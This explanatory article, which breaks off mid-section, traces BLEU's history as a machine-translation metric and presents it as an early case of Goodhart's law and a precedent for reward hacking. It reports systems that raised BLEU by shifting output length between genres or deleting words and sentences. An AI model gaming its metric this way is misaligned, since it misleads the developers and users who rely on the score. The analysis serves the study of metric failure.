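# The BLEU score in machine translation as an early case of Goodhart's law

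## How BLEU works and how translation systems were tuned to it

BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", is an automatic score for machine translation. It rates a system's output by the word sequences it shares with human translations of the same text. Scores range from 0 to 1, though researchers often write them as 0 to 100. Four researchers at IBM introduced BLEU in 2002, and it became the field's most common measure of translation quality. From 2003, developers also used it as a target, adjusting their systems to score as high as possible.

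This second use makes BLEU an early test of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people make it a target. It also makes BLEU a possible precedent for reward hacking, in which a trained AI system scores well on its reward without doing what its designers intended. Judging whether the precedent holds requires separating the claim that BLEU is a rough measure of translation quality from the claim that optimizing for BLEU made it a worse one.

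### Why developers wanted an automatic score

In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues pointed out that human evaluation of translations was expensive, could take months, and involved labour that could not be reused on the next version of a system. Developers changed their systems daily and needed to know which changes had helped. With BLEU, professional translators produce reference translations of a test text once. After that, evaluating a system "takes only seconds", as Papineni wrote in *Machine Translation Evaluation* (2002).

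The human judgments that BLEU stands in for usually rate fluency and adequacy separately. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006), which criticizes the field's reliance on BLEU, describes the scales used in the annual evaluation run by NIST, the US standards institute. Judges first saw only the machine's output and rated its fluency from 1 (incomprehensible) to 5 (flawless English). They then saw a reference translation and rated adequacy, meaning how much of the reference's meaning the output expressed, from 1 (none) to 5 (all).

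### The formula

The simplest way to score overlap is precision, the share of the output's words that occur in some reference, but a bad translation can easily score high on it. Papineni and colleagues gave the example of an output consisting of the word "the" seven times, with "The cat is on the mat" as a reference. All seven words occur in the reference, so precision is 7/7. BLEU therefore clips the count, crediting each word at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference. Here "the" occurs twice, so the clipped precision is 2/7.

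BLEU applies the same rule to n-grams, sequences of n consecutive words, for n from 1 to 4. For each length, it divides the total number of clipped matches in the test set by the number of n-grams of that length in the output, which gives four precisions, p₁ to p₄. The IBM group reasoned that single words mostly reflect adequacy and longer sequences reflect fluency. Because precision falls steeply as n grows, the group combined the four precisions with a geometric mean, the fourth root of their product. A maximum length of four words gave the best agreement with the group's English-speaking judges, though three and five did about as well.

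Precision has a second hole, which is length. The two-word output "of the" can have perfect precision against a reference of sixteen words. The usual remedy is recall, the share of the reference that the output covers, but recall works badly with several references, since an output that covered every translator's choice of words would read "I always invariably perpetually do". BLEU uses a brevity penalty (BP) instead:

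$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Here c is the total length of the output, and r is the sum, over all sentences, of the length of the reference closest in length to the output sentence. For the output "of the" against a sixteen-word reference, the penalty is e⁻⁷, less than 0.001. Overly long outputs need no separate penalty because the extra words already lower precision. The penalty compares totals for the whole test set, so one sentence can be too short if another makes up the length. Some later optimizers exploited this.

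Callison-Burch and colleagues' running example, a sentence from the 2005 NIST evaluation, shows how BLEU is calculated. The sentence is about a prisoner named Orejuela on the way to a plane. The machine translated it as "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane ..." This translation has 18 tokens, counting punctuation marks, and there are four reference translations.

| Length of sequence | Matches | Sequences in the output | Precision |
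|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 15 | 18 | 0.83 |
| 2 words | 10 | 17 | 0.59 |
| 3 words | 5 | 16 | 0.31 |
| 4 words | 3 | 15 | 0.20 |

The three unmatched tokens are "when", "taken" and the second comma, which BLEU clips because no reference has more than one comma. The geometric mean of the four precisions is 0.42. The reference closest in length also has 18 tokens, so the brevity penalty is e⁰ = 1 and BLEU is about 0.42.

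The output leaves out the name of the man who appeared calm, and its last clause has no verb. The BLEU score reflects little of this. Putting "Orejuela" back at the front raises the score only to about 0.43. Papineni and colleagues wrote that scores on single sentences would often differ from human judgment, but they relied on the errors averaging out over a large test set.

### The evidence for BLEU in 2002

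To test the score, the IBM group compared Chinese news translated into English by three commercial machine systems and two human translators. One of the humans was a native speaker of English, and the other was a native speaker of neither language. On about 500 sentences, scored against two reference translations, the machines got 0.053, 0.083 and 0.093, and the humans got 0.193 and 0.257.

Twenty judges, none of them a professional translator, then rated five translations of each of 50 source sentences on a scale from 1 to 5. Ten were native English speakers, who judged only readability and fluency. The other ten were native Chinese speakers living in the United States, who could compare the English with the original. BLEU's correlation with the average ratings was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers.

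Those correlations are calculated from five points that fall into two clusters, humans and machines. About 90 percent of the variance in the five BLEU scores lies between the clusters. A metric that gave every machine 0 and every human 1 would correlate with BLEU at 0.95, so a good part of the reported correlation may reflect how much better human translators were than the commercial software of 2002. Even ignoring the clustering, the standard 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.96 on five points runs from about 0.5 to nearly 1.

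The comparisons within each cluster are more informative, and their results are mixed. BLEU did well on the machines. It ranked them in the same order as the judges did, and in both BLEU and the English speakers' ratings, the larger of the two gaps between neighbouring machines was about three times the smaller. The two human translators' BLEU scores differed by more than those of the best and worst machines. The English speakers also saw a difference between the two humans, but the Chinese speakers, the only judges who could check the meaning against the source, found no significant one. The group attributed this to the Chinese speakers paying more attention to adequacy than to fluency.

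Papineni reported similar correlations for translation into English from Arabic (0.98) and from French and Spanish (0.94 to 0.99, depending on whether the judges rated adequacy or fluency), so the Chinese result was probably not a fluke. But BLEU was new, so nobody had optimized any of the translations in these tests for it.

### Tuning a system to the score

The systems that developers went on to optimize were statistical. A statistical translation system learns from a large collection of translated texts, and the phrase-based kind assembles its output from short phrases that it has seen translated before. For any source sentence it can assemble an enormous number of candidate translations, and it has to choose one. Neubig and Watanabe (2016), in *Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, describe the standard way of choosing. The system computes a set of numbers, called features,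 for each candidate e and adds them up with weights:

$$\text{score}(e) = w_1 h_1(e) + w_2 h_2(e) + \dots + w_M h_M(e)$$

The features might include the probability of the phrase translations used, the fluency of the result according to a model of English, and its length. A standard system had around 20 features and output the candidate with the highest weighted total, so the weights determined which translation the user read. Choosing the weights is called tuning.

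One earlier approach chose weights that made good translations probable under the model. Och (2003), in *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, proposed searching directly for the weights whose output scores best on the evaluation metric. The method, known as MERT, goes as follows:

1. Set aside a development set of about a thousand sentences with reference translations, separate from the text on which the system learned its phrases.
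2. Translate these sentences with the current weights and keep a list of the best candidates for each.
3. Vary one weight while holding the others fixed, and find the value at which the top-ranked candidates together have the highest BLEU. Do this for every weight, make the change that helps most, and repeat until no change helps.
4. Translate the development set again with the new weights, add any new candidates to the lists, and return to step 3. Stop when no new candidates turn up.

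Step 3 is difficult because BLEU does not change smoothly as a weight changes. In an example from Neubig and Watanabe, two candidate translations of one sentence have totals that depend on γ, the amount added to one weight. Candidate A's total is 2.5 − 0.8γ and candidate B's is 2 − 0.5γ. At γ = 1, A leads by 1.7 to 1.5, so the system outputs A. At γ = 2, B leads by 1.0 to 0.9. The output switches from A to B at γ ≈ 1.67, where the totals are equal.

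Suppose that A has a BLEU score of 0.30 and B has a score of 0.42. As γ rises from 1 to 1.6, the totals inside the system change, but the output is still A and BLEU stays at 0.30. At 1.67, BLEU jumps to 0.42 and stays there. BLEU is therefore a step function of the weight. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so methods that improve a score by following its slope don't work. MERT instead computes every crossing point for every sentence, calculates BLEU on each flat stretch between them, and picks the stretch with the highest score.

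This procedure can use metrics other than BLEU, so Och expected better measures to lead to better translation. The field adopted the method quickly. By 2006, according to Callison-Burch and colleagues, statistical translation researchers relied on BLEU to judge small changes to their systems and to set the weights through MERT. In his lecture slides *Statistical Machine Translation*, Koehn (2008) listed automatic tuning among the reasons for having automatic metrics.

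MERT can exploit BLEU only to a limited extent, because it adjusts a couple of dozen weights and can select only from translations that the system already produces. Later versions searched more of these translations. *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation* (Macherey, Och and colleagues, 2008) increased the number of candidates by several orders of magnitude, with moderate gains in BLEU.

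MERT can also overfit, which is a separate problem from Goodhart's law. With too many features, the weights fit peculiarities of the development set, and the system's BLEU score on new text is lower than expected. Developers can detect this without human judges. But if a system has learned to score well on BLEU without translating well, its score on new text may still be excellent, and only human ratings or some other independent check will reveal the problem.

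### Goodhart's law, and two ways a metric can fail

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article *'Improving ratings'*, on auditing in British universities.

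Both versions are about measures that were sound to begin with. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) argues that the law concerns genuine regularities that hold only under the institutional arrangements in force when the data were collected. BLEU's correlation with human ratings in 2002 looks like such a regularity. It held for translators and software that had no connection with BLEU, and MERT then changed how developers built the systems.

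BLEU was a rough measure of quality before any system was tuned to it. In 2002 it already gave no credit for a correct synonym that appeared in none of the references, and this would have been true even if Och had never proposed MERT. A rough metric can still be a useful target, as long as raising it tends to raise quality too. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of artificial agents, uses the term "regressional Goodhart" for what happens when such an imperfect proxy guides a choice. The option with the highest score usually turns out less good than its score suggested, though it may well still be the best one available.

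The essay uses "extremal Goodhart" for cases where optimization pushes into a region where the old correlation no longer holds. Weak optimization may not reveal the problem, which appears only when the search is strong enough to reach unusual cases. For BLEU, these would be outputs unlike any in the 2002 comparison, where high scores no longer go with high ratings. Over-optimization in this sense means continuing to raise BLEU after translation quality stops improving.

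El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which raising the metric further does not help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how the discrepancy between metric and goal is distributed, and that harm becomes possible when very large discrepancies are too common. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a benign case, in which the correlation between metric and goal fades among the highest scores but the goal still reaches its maximum. In translation, BLEU might stop distinguishing good systems from slightly better ones even though tuning to it had improved all of them. A falling correlation alone therefore does not show that optimization did harm.

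The two claims about BLEU therefore need different evidence. Two translations with the same score but clearly different human ratings are enough to show that BLEU is a rough measure, wherever the translations came from. To show over-optimization, someone has to tune the same system harder for BLEU, over time or across settings, and ask people whether its translations got better.

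## The 2006 paper: a counting argument and two failed rankings

At a conference in Trento in April 2006, Callison-Burch and colleagues argued that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. They supported this with a count of the different strings of words that receive the same score, and with two evaluations in which human judges ranked real systems differently from the way their BLEU scores ranked them.

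### How many translations share a score

BLEU ignores where in the sentence the matching sequences appear. Cutting a translation between any two neighbouring words that do not occur as a pair in a reference shows how much freedom this leaves. The machine's sentence about Orejuela has 18 tokens, which form 17 neighbouring pairs, and 10 of these match. Cutting at the other seven produces eight fragments: "Appeared calm", "when", "he was", "taken", "to the American plane", a comma, "which will" and "to Miami, Florida."

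A matching sequence of two or more words cannot run across a cut, since it would then contain a pair that does not match. Every match therefore lies inside one fragment and survives when the fragments change places. The length stays the same too, so the brevity penalty does not move. One possible order is:

> which will taken to Miami, Florida. when he was, Appeared calm to the American plane

This scores 0.42, exactly as the original did.

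In general, a sentence of k tokens has k − 1 neighbouring pairs. If b of them match, cutting the sentence at the other k − 1 − b leaves k − b fragments, which can be arranged in (k − b)! orders. For the Orejuela sentence this is 8! = 40,320. Some orders create new matches, which can only raise the score.

The number of possible orders falls as a translation gets closer to a reference. An output identical to a reference is a single fragment, so it has only one order. Systems in 2005 were far from matching the references. Callison-Burch and colleagues plotted the number of orders for every sentence from the system with the second-highest BLEU score in that year's NIST evaluation. For some sentences it exceeded 10⁷³, which requires at least 55 fragments.

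The words can change as well as their order. The unmatched "when" and "taken" add nothing to the score, so replacing them with "black" and "helicopters" would not change it. The matching words can also be replaced, as long as the new ones form as many matching sequences. The group used pieces of the four references to assemble a string that begins "was being led to the calm as he was would take carry him". It also scores about 0.42, although it includes both "take" and "carry", which different translators had chosen for the same word in the source.

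Hovy and Ravichandran had made a similar point in 2003 with a smaller example, which Way (2018) repeats in *Quality expectations of machine translation*. The reference is "The President frequently makes his vacation in Crawford Texas." The sentences "George Bush often takes a holiday in Crawford Texas." and "holiday often Bush a takes George in Crawford Texas." get the same BLEU score, because only the last three words and the full stop of each match the reference. Way adds that "George rhododendron" would score as well as "George Bush".

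No reader would find all 40,320 versions of the Orejuela sentence equally good, so translations of very different quality can share a score. The argument doesn't show how often this matters. A phrase-based system also rates its candidates with a model of English, which should keep most scrambled sentences from reaching the top, regardless of their BLEU scores. And if every system made the errors BLEU misses at about the same rate, BLEU could still rank the systems correctly. Callison-Burch and colleagues acknowledged that their variants were artificial and the point theoretical, and then looked for failures among real systems.

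### The 2005 NIST evaluation

One of the failed rankings comes from NIST's 2005 evaluation, which included translating 100 Arabic news articles into English. NIST scored the entries with BLEU against four reference translations. Human judges, two per sentence, also rated seven of the Arabic entries without seeing the Arabic text. The entry they rated highest ranked only sixth by BLEU.

Callison-Burch and colleagues calculated R², the share of the variation in human ratings that a straight-line relationship with BLEU accounts for, with and without this entry:

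| Human rating | All seven entries | Without the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| Fluency | 0.002 | 0.742 |

With only seven points, one entry can greatly change the correlation. An R² of 0.14 corresponds to a correlation of 0.37, with a standard 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.5 to 0.9. A single unusual entry lowered the correlation here, whereas the wide gap between humans and machines had helped raise it in the 2002 tests.

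The entry came from Callison-Burch's company, Linear B, and was unusual because people had helped to write it. Callison-Burch's *Linear B System Description for the 2005 NIST MT Evaluation Exercise* describes how English speakers who knew no Arabic produced the translations. Some edited the output of the University of Edinburgh's system, which was also in the evaluation. Others picked English phrases from a chart of likely translations and then edited the result. They could look up names on Google. The Edinburgh system had produced the headline "Emphasize that Turkey Would Reject Any Pressures to Press for Recognition of the Cyprus". The human-aided version was "Erdogan Confirms That Turkey Will Reject Any Pressure To Urge It To Recognize Cyprus". Callison-Burch had planned from the start to compare the entry's BLEU rank with its human rank, rather than choosing the entry after seeing the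 results.

In its official results, NIST (2005) called the entry "not directly comparable" with the others because its editors had information from after the cut-off date for training data. This is a fair objection to naming Linear B the winner of a contest between systems. It matters less for a test of BLEU, which should give better translations higher scores however they were made.

The same results show that BLEU partly reflected the editing. Linear B scored 0.430, compared with 0.397 for Edinburgh, whose output was the starting point for much of that editing. But five fully automatic systems, led by Google at 0.513, scored higher than Linear B, although the judges rated all five lower.

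Two translations of one sentence show how this could happen. In the reference translation, the Iranian minister Kharazi would boycott a conference after Jordan's king accused Iran of "meddling" in Iraq. The system that came second by BLEU left out the boycott. Its output had 27 matching words, 20 matching pairs, 15 triples and 10 sequences of four. Linear B's version had similar counts of 24, 19, 15 and 12. Linear B had the facts right but wrote "will not attend" and "interfering" where the reference had "would boycott" and "meddling". The two judges gave the first translation 3 and 2 for both adequacy and fluency, and gave Linear B's 5 and 4 for both.

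The other six entries were phrase-based statistical systems trained on the same translated texts, and most of the teams had tuned their systems' weights with MERT to maximize BLEU. The failed ranking therefore has two possible explanations. Linear B's editors may have written good English that differed from the references, which BLEU would have underrated however the other systems were tuned. Or tuning may have raised the other systems' BLEU scores more than it improved their translations. The evaluation results can't show which explanation is right, because no untuned versions of the same systems were included.

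The R² of 0.87 among those six is some evidence against the strongest form of the second explanation, because most of them were tuned for BLEU and BLEU still tracked their adequacy closely. However, if tuning had inflated all six scores by a similar amount, the correlation would be just as high.

A different metric did better on the same data. In *Linguistic Features for Automatic Evaluation of Heterogenous MT Systems*, Giménez and Màrquez (2007) traced such failures to vocabulary, since systems built on different principles do not use the same words. They proposed checking instead whether the verbs in the output have the same arguments as those in the reference, roughly who did what to whom. Koehn (2007) reported in the lecture slides *Evaluating Evaluation* that this metric correlated with the 2005 human ratings at 0.6 to 0.7, against 0.06 for BLEU. The result fits the first explanation,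 because the new metric doesn't depend on exact wording, but it doesn't rule out the second, because nobody had tuned a 2005 system to the new metric.

### Systran against two statistical systems

For their second case, Callison-Burch and colleagues ran their own test, comparing Systran, a commercial system that translated by hand-written rules, with two statistical systems on French-to-English translation of Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings. They trained the stronger statistical system on the whole collection, 14 to 15 million words in each language, and tuned it with MERT. For the weaker one, they trained several systems on smaller portions and chose one whose BLEU score was close to Systran's but still higher. It had learned from 1/64 of the data, roughly 230,000 words per language.

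BLEU, calculated on 2,000 sentences the systems had not seen, therefore ranked Systran last of the three. Three judges then rated each system's translations of 300 sentences for fluency and adequacy. They rated Systran far better than its BLEU score suggested, so the group doubted that BLEU could fairly compare systems built on different principles.

The statistical systems were trained on the Parliament's translations and then tested on more of its text, so they had a chance to pick up the exact phrasing of the references. Systran had no such training, so its low score might be due as much to unfamiliar material as to its method.

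Koehn and Monz (2006), in *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages*, provide a way to check. They ran a contest among 14 teams with two sets of test sentences, 2,000 from Europarl and 1,064 from newspaper-style editorials on general politics and economics. The organizers had added the editorials late and had not warned the teams. Volunteers from the participating groups rated the translations, without judging their own institution's systems. Systran took part in four of the six translation directions, with these places by average score:

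| Direction | Systems | Europarl, BLEU | Europarl, adequacy | Editorials, BLEU | Editorials, adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | 10 | 10th | 9th | 9th | 3rd |
| German to English | 10 | 10th | 9th | 8th | 1st |
| English to French | 7 | 7th | 4th | 1st | 1st |
| English to German | 7 | 7th | 6th | 2nd | 1st |

The ranks are rough because the human ratings could reliably separate only about half of all pairs of systems. On the Europarl text, they also understate the disagreement between BLEU and the judges. In French to English, Systran scored 21.4 on BLEU's 100-point scale and the University of Valencia's statistical system scored 24.1, but the judges rated Systran's adequacy 0.08 points below the average for the same sentences and Valencia's 0.76 below. Koehn and Monz concluded that their Europarl results confirmed the earlier finding, and that the effect was much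 less obvious on the editorials.

Unfamiliar text thus seems to explain a good part of Systran's low scores, but not all of them. On the editorials, where the statistical systems no longer had an advantage, BLEU's ranking of Systran matched the judges' ranking for translation into French or German. For translation into English, BLEU still ranked Systran near the bottom, while the judges ranked it near the top. Koehn and Monz suspected that BLEU favors the exact jargon over acceptable synonyms, but noted that this could not fully explain the difference.

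Human judges disagreed with BLEU and other automatic metrics again in 2007. In Koehn's slides on that year's contest, Systran was top in 32 percent of the human comparisons and in 2 percent of those made with 11 automatic metrics.

### What the paper leaves open about tuning

Both cases compare different kinds of systems. Callison-Burch and colleagues never tuned a single system further to BLEU and asked judges whether its translations had improved, and they did not mention Goodhart's law. Their real examples show good translations that scored too low, not over-optimization. They based the idea that a system's BLEU score could rise without any real improvement on the counting argument.

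Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn still recommended BLEU for tracking broad changes to a single system, comparing systems that work in similar ways, and tuning feature weights "until a better metric has been proposed". They advised against using it to compare systems with very different methods, to look for improvements in aspects of translation that it models badly, or to detect improvements that occur rarely in the test text. They expected other automatic metrics of the time to have similar faults.

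Callison-Burch and colleagues' worry about the field's direction comes closer to Goodhart's law. Some researchers had tried to help systems choose the right sense of ambiguous words, and others had added information about grammar, but these projects had failed to raise BLEU. Callison-Burch and colleagues suggested that they might deserve another look with targeted human evaluation. If researchers kept only the ideas that raised BLEU, the whole field was optimizing for it, even if no individual system was overtuned. The field would then miss improvements that nobody pursued, and such losses are hard to observe. The paper offered no example of a discarded idea that turned out to work.

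According to Marie, who reviewed 37 critical studies in *12 Critical Flaws of BLEU*, the field largely ignored this call. Marie also quotes a 2021 study by Kocmi and colleagues at Microsoft, who concluded that relying on BLEU alone had "impeded the development of improved models". Neural translation is a partial counterexample. Way cites a comparison in which a neural system made about half as many word-order errors as its closest statistical rival and 17 percent fewer errors in word choice. He thought the typical gain of about two BLEU points understated such progress. But scores did rise, and the neural system in that comparison led by more than five points, so researchers using BLEU could still see the improvement.

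### Surveys of BLEU's validity and use

In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, Reiter (2018) collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers, including the 2005 NIST figures. Most correlations were 0.70 or higher for whole translation systems, but they were generally poor for individual texts and for tasks other than translation. Reiter concluded that BLEU was suitable for diagnostic work during development but should not be the main evidence for a scientific claim that one method is better than another.

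The correlations also varied widely between similar tests. In ten annual contests on news translation between English and German, they ranged from −0.43 to 0.90. Reiter could not test the suggestion that BLEU is biased against certain kinds of system, because many papers did not state how the systems worked. Some of the high correlations may also overstate how well BLEU works. Marie's review cites a 2020 study in which Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found that strong correlations were partly due to outlying systems that were very easy to distinguish from the rest using BLEU.

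Researchers kept using BLEU as their main evidence. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 and found BLEU scores in 98.8 percent of them. BLEU was the only evaluation of translation quality in 74.3 percent of the papers, and in 82.1 percent of those from 2019 and 2020. Researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics over the same decade, but 89 percent of these never appeared in the surveyed conferences' translation papers, except in the ones that introduced them.

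Little had changed by 2023. Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, reviewed 345 papers from two leading conferences between 2020 and 2023. BLEU appeared in 341 of them. The next most common metric, COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translations, appeared in 36.

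## Experiments that optimized translation systems for BLEU

Researchers continued to use BLEU both to tune systems and to report results. How much tuning for BLEU harmed translations depended mainly on how tightly the optimizer was constrained. When developers tuned only a few weights, the translations compared well with those of systems tuned to most other metrics. But most sentences got worse when a search could change any phrase and optimized only for BLEU. There is less evidence on cases between these extremes, and people judged the same system before and after further optimization in only two of the experiments.

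Tuning directly to human ratings was too expensive. Zaidan and Callison-Burch (2009), in *Feasibility of Human-in-the-loop Minimum Error Rate Training*, assumed that a person would take ten seconds to assess each candidate translation and be paid ten cents for it. At that rate, assessing 100 candidates for each of 1,000 sentences would take 35 working days and cost $10,000, and MERT needs new scores in every round. Calculating BLEU took minutes and cost nothing. Researchers who doubted BLEU therefore looked for a better automatic metric to tune to.

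### Tuning a handful of weights

The obvious candidates were metrics that tracked human ratings more closely than BLEU did. In *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*, Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010) tried several of them on a phrase-based system with 14 weights for Chinese and 16 for Arabic. These included TERp, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into a reference, and METEOR, which matches individual words and accepts synonyms. For 200 sentences per language, crowd workers saw a reference and two outputs and chose the output that was easier to read and better conveyed the meaning.

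For Chinese, the workers preferred BLEU-tuned output to TERp-tuned output in 57.5 percent of cases. For Arabic, they preferred BLEU-tuned output in 62 percent of cases when the alternative was tuned to "ranking METEOR", a version of METEOR fitted to human rankings. Most other comparisons were close to even, including BLEU against TERp for Arabic. The study lists 25 comparisons, so one or two could pass the usual 5 percent significance threshold by chance. The Arabic result remains significant after correcting for this, but the Chinese result does not.

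Och had expected better measures to lead to better translation, but Cer and colleagues concluded that a metric that correlates with human ratings is not necessarily a good target for tuning. Standard METEOR, for example, gives much more weight to recall than to precision, which favors long outputs. Systems tuned to it did badly on several other metrics, and weighting precision and recall equally largely fixed this.

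The problem with TERp was different, as tuning to it gave erratic results. Over five runs from different starting points, the BLEU scores of TERp-tuned systems had a standard deviation of 2.5 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 0.3 for BLEU-tuned systems. The judges' preference for the BLEU-tuned system over the TERp-tuned one may partly reflect an unlucky TERp run.

MERT was not a very powerful optimizer of BLEU either. In the Chinese test, a system tuned to a version of BLEU that counts sequences of up to three words scored 0.7 points higher on ordinary BLEU than the one tuned to ordinary BLEU.

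A year later, Liu, Dahlmeier and Ng (2011) reported in *Better Evaluation Metrics Lead to Better Machine Translation* that a metric called TESLA-M was a better tuning target than BLEU. TESLA-M also compares n-grams, but it gives credit for synonyms, puts little weight on function words such as "the", and emphasizes recall. They used MERT to tune the same statistical system to each metric. Four judges per source language then ranked the English translations of 200 sentences.

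| Source language | BLEU score when tuned to BLEU | BLEU score when tuned to TESLA-M | Preferred BLEU tuning | Preferred TESLA-M tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 52.4 | 50.1 | 29.1% | 52.1% |
| Spanish | 56.4 | 52.5 | 31.0% | 50.6% |
| German | 49.6 | 45.6 | 28.1% | 36.9% |

The remaining judgments were ties. In all three languages the judges preferred the system with the lower BLEU score, although the judges for German agreed with each other only slightly more than they would have by chance.

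Length explains part of the preference. The brevity penalty kept the BLEU-tuned systems' average sentence length close to the human translators' (22.4 words against 22), while the TESLA-M-tuned systems averaged 26.6. But Liu and colleagues found that the BLEU-tuned translations often felt too short, because they dropped function words and chose shorter paraphrases. For example, one read "it is not certain that the state can act without money", where the TESLA-M version had "without this money".

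Neither study included an untuned system, so neither can show whether tuning to BLEU made translations better or worse. In *Automatic Evaluation Measures for Statistical Machine Translation System Optimization*, Mauser, Hasan and Ney (2008) did follow a single Chinese-to-English system as they tuned it to BLEU, and calculated four other metrics after each round. These mostly improved along with BLEU, with some decline in later rounds. The decline might be a sign of mild over-optimization, but nobody rated the translations, and the other metrics, like BLEU, compare words with reference translations.

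### Exploits found in practice

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn had considered BLEU suitable for comparing versions of a single system. In *Decomposability of Translation Metrics for Improved Evaluation and Efficient Algorithms*, Chiang, DeNeefe and colleagues (2008) found that it could be unreliable even for this purpose, mainly because the brevity penalty depends on total lengths across the test set.

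A made-up example shows how a system can gain from this. Suppose that the references contain 100 words of newswire and 100 words of weblogs, and that a simplified BLEU counts only single words. Newswire is easier to translate, so more of the system's words match there. The system then shifts 20 words of its output from weblogs to newswire:

| Output | Newswire score | Weblog score | Combined score |
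|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words each | 60/100 = 0.60 | 30/100 = 0.30 | 90/200 = 0.45 |
| 120 newswire, 80 weblog | 70/120 = 0.58 | 24/80 × 0.78 = 0.23 | 94/200 = 0.47 |

The factor of 0.78 is the brevity penalty for the weblogs when they are scored alone. The combined score has no penalty because the total is still 200 words. It improves even though each half scores worse on its own.

Chiang and colleagues saw the same thing in Arabic-to-English translation. They tuned one system on newswire, one on weblogs, and one on a mixture:

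| Test text | Separate systems, BLEU | Mixed system, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Newswire | 51.1 | 47.9 |
| Weblogs | 16.8 | 16.3 |
| Both together | 30.4 | 31.5 |

The mixed system's newswire output was 14 percent longer than the reference length, and its weblog output was 13 percent shorter. Nobody had designed the system to exploit BLEU's brevity penalty. The newswire references used fewer English words per Arabic word than the weblog references did, so a system that used the same ratio in both genres produced extra words in newswire, the easier genre.

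The group collected no human ratings, so "worse on each genre" means only a lower BLEU score. On three other metrics, the mixed system's newswire translations scored higher than the specialized system's. The example proves that a system can raise its BLEU score by redistributing its words, but not that readers would have preferred the separate systems.

The second exploit was leaving words out. The group added rules that let a Chinese-to-English system translate a word as nothing, and MERT set the weight that controlled how often it did so. The system deleted 7.7 percent of the words in the test text, and its BLEU score rose from 39.3 to 40.1. Some deletions were correct, since certain Chinese particles have no English counterpart. Others lost content, as when the system wrote "become new foreign investment hotspot" where the reference had "urban construction becomes new hotspot for foreign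 investment in qinghai".

To separate useful deletions from harmful ones, Chiang and colleagues built another version that could delete only whole sentences. Deleting a sentence cannot make the rest of the text more fluent, because the system translated each sentence independently. This version removed sentences containing 8.6 percent of the test words, yet its BLEU score was 39.1, not significantly below the original 39.3. A missing sentence is a serious fault even without human ratings to confirm it, so the test shows that BLEU was insensitive to a serious fault. It does not show over-optimization, which is a stronger finding, because the score did not rise. The score of the word-deleting version did rise, so that version is a better candidate for over-optimization, but without human ratings nobody can tell how much of the gain reflected better translation.

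The group's repair was to stop long sentences from compensating for short ones. If cᵢ is the length of output sentence i and rᵢ is its reference length, the stricter penalty is

$$\text{BP}_{\text{strict}} = e^{\,1 - r/c'}, \qquad r = \sum_i r_i, \qquad c' = \sum_i \min(c_i, r_i)$$

Each sentence's length now counts only up to the length of its reference. If every newswire sentence in the made-up example is too long and every weblog sentence is too short, c′ is 100 + 80 = 180. The resulting penalty of 0.89 lowers the combined score from 0.47 to 0.42, below the 0.45 for even output.

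The repair also worked on the real systems. After retuning with the stricter penalty, the separate systems scored slightly higher than the mixed one on the combined text, 29.5 to 29.3. The version that could delete sentences almost stopped deleting them, and the other version deleted 5.0 percent of words instead of 7.7 percent. The revised metric also correlated better with human judgments from a 2007 contest.

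Fixing one fault in BLEU removed the corresponding fault from the systems but left BLEU's other faults, such as its failure to account for where matching sequences appear. This fits a remark by the organizers of NIST's MetricsMATR (2008), a contest for new metrics, that some translation systems optimize their scores on a metric and that "these optimizations fail in the same respects that the metrics fail."

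### Neural systems

Neural translation systems have far more adjustable parameters than phrase-based ones, but their standard training adjusts these parameters to make the reference translations probable, without using BLEU. BLEU can still affect the result if developers use it to guide design choices or in an extra stage of training.

Freitag, Foster and colleagues suspected that the reference translations were part of BLEU's problem (*Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation*, 2020). Human translators tend to follow the structure of the source text, so comparing output with their work favors literal translation. The researchers had people paraphrase English-to-German references as much as possible. They then built one system to score well on BLEU with the ordinary references and another to score well with the paraphrased ones.

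The two targets led to different designs. Combining the predictions of four models raised BLEU on the ordinary references but slightly lowered it on the paraphrases, so only the first system used this technique. Each system also reranked its 50 best candidates for every sentence, using a weighted combination of 23 model scores, and MERT set the weights. Professional linguists then compared the results, rating 1,000 sentences for overall quality and 1,000 for fluency:

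| Measure | Built for ordinary BLEU | Built for paraphrase BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, ordinary references | 45.0 | 39.8 |
| BLEU, paraphrased references | 13.4 | 13.7 |
| Human quality rating (0 to 6) | 4.27 | 4.72 |
| Preferred for fluency | 27.2% | 63.8% |

The better system, built for paraphrase BLEU, scored more than five points lower on ordinary BLEU, so a developer relying on ordinary BLEU would have discarded it. It translated "Tomorrow's a different beast" as "Morgen ist alles anders" ("Tomorrow everything is different"), while the other system translated it literally as "Morgen ist ein anderes Biest".

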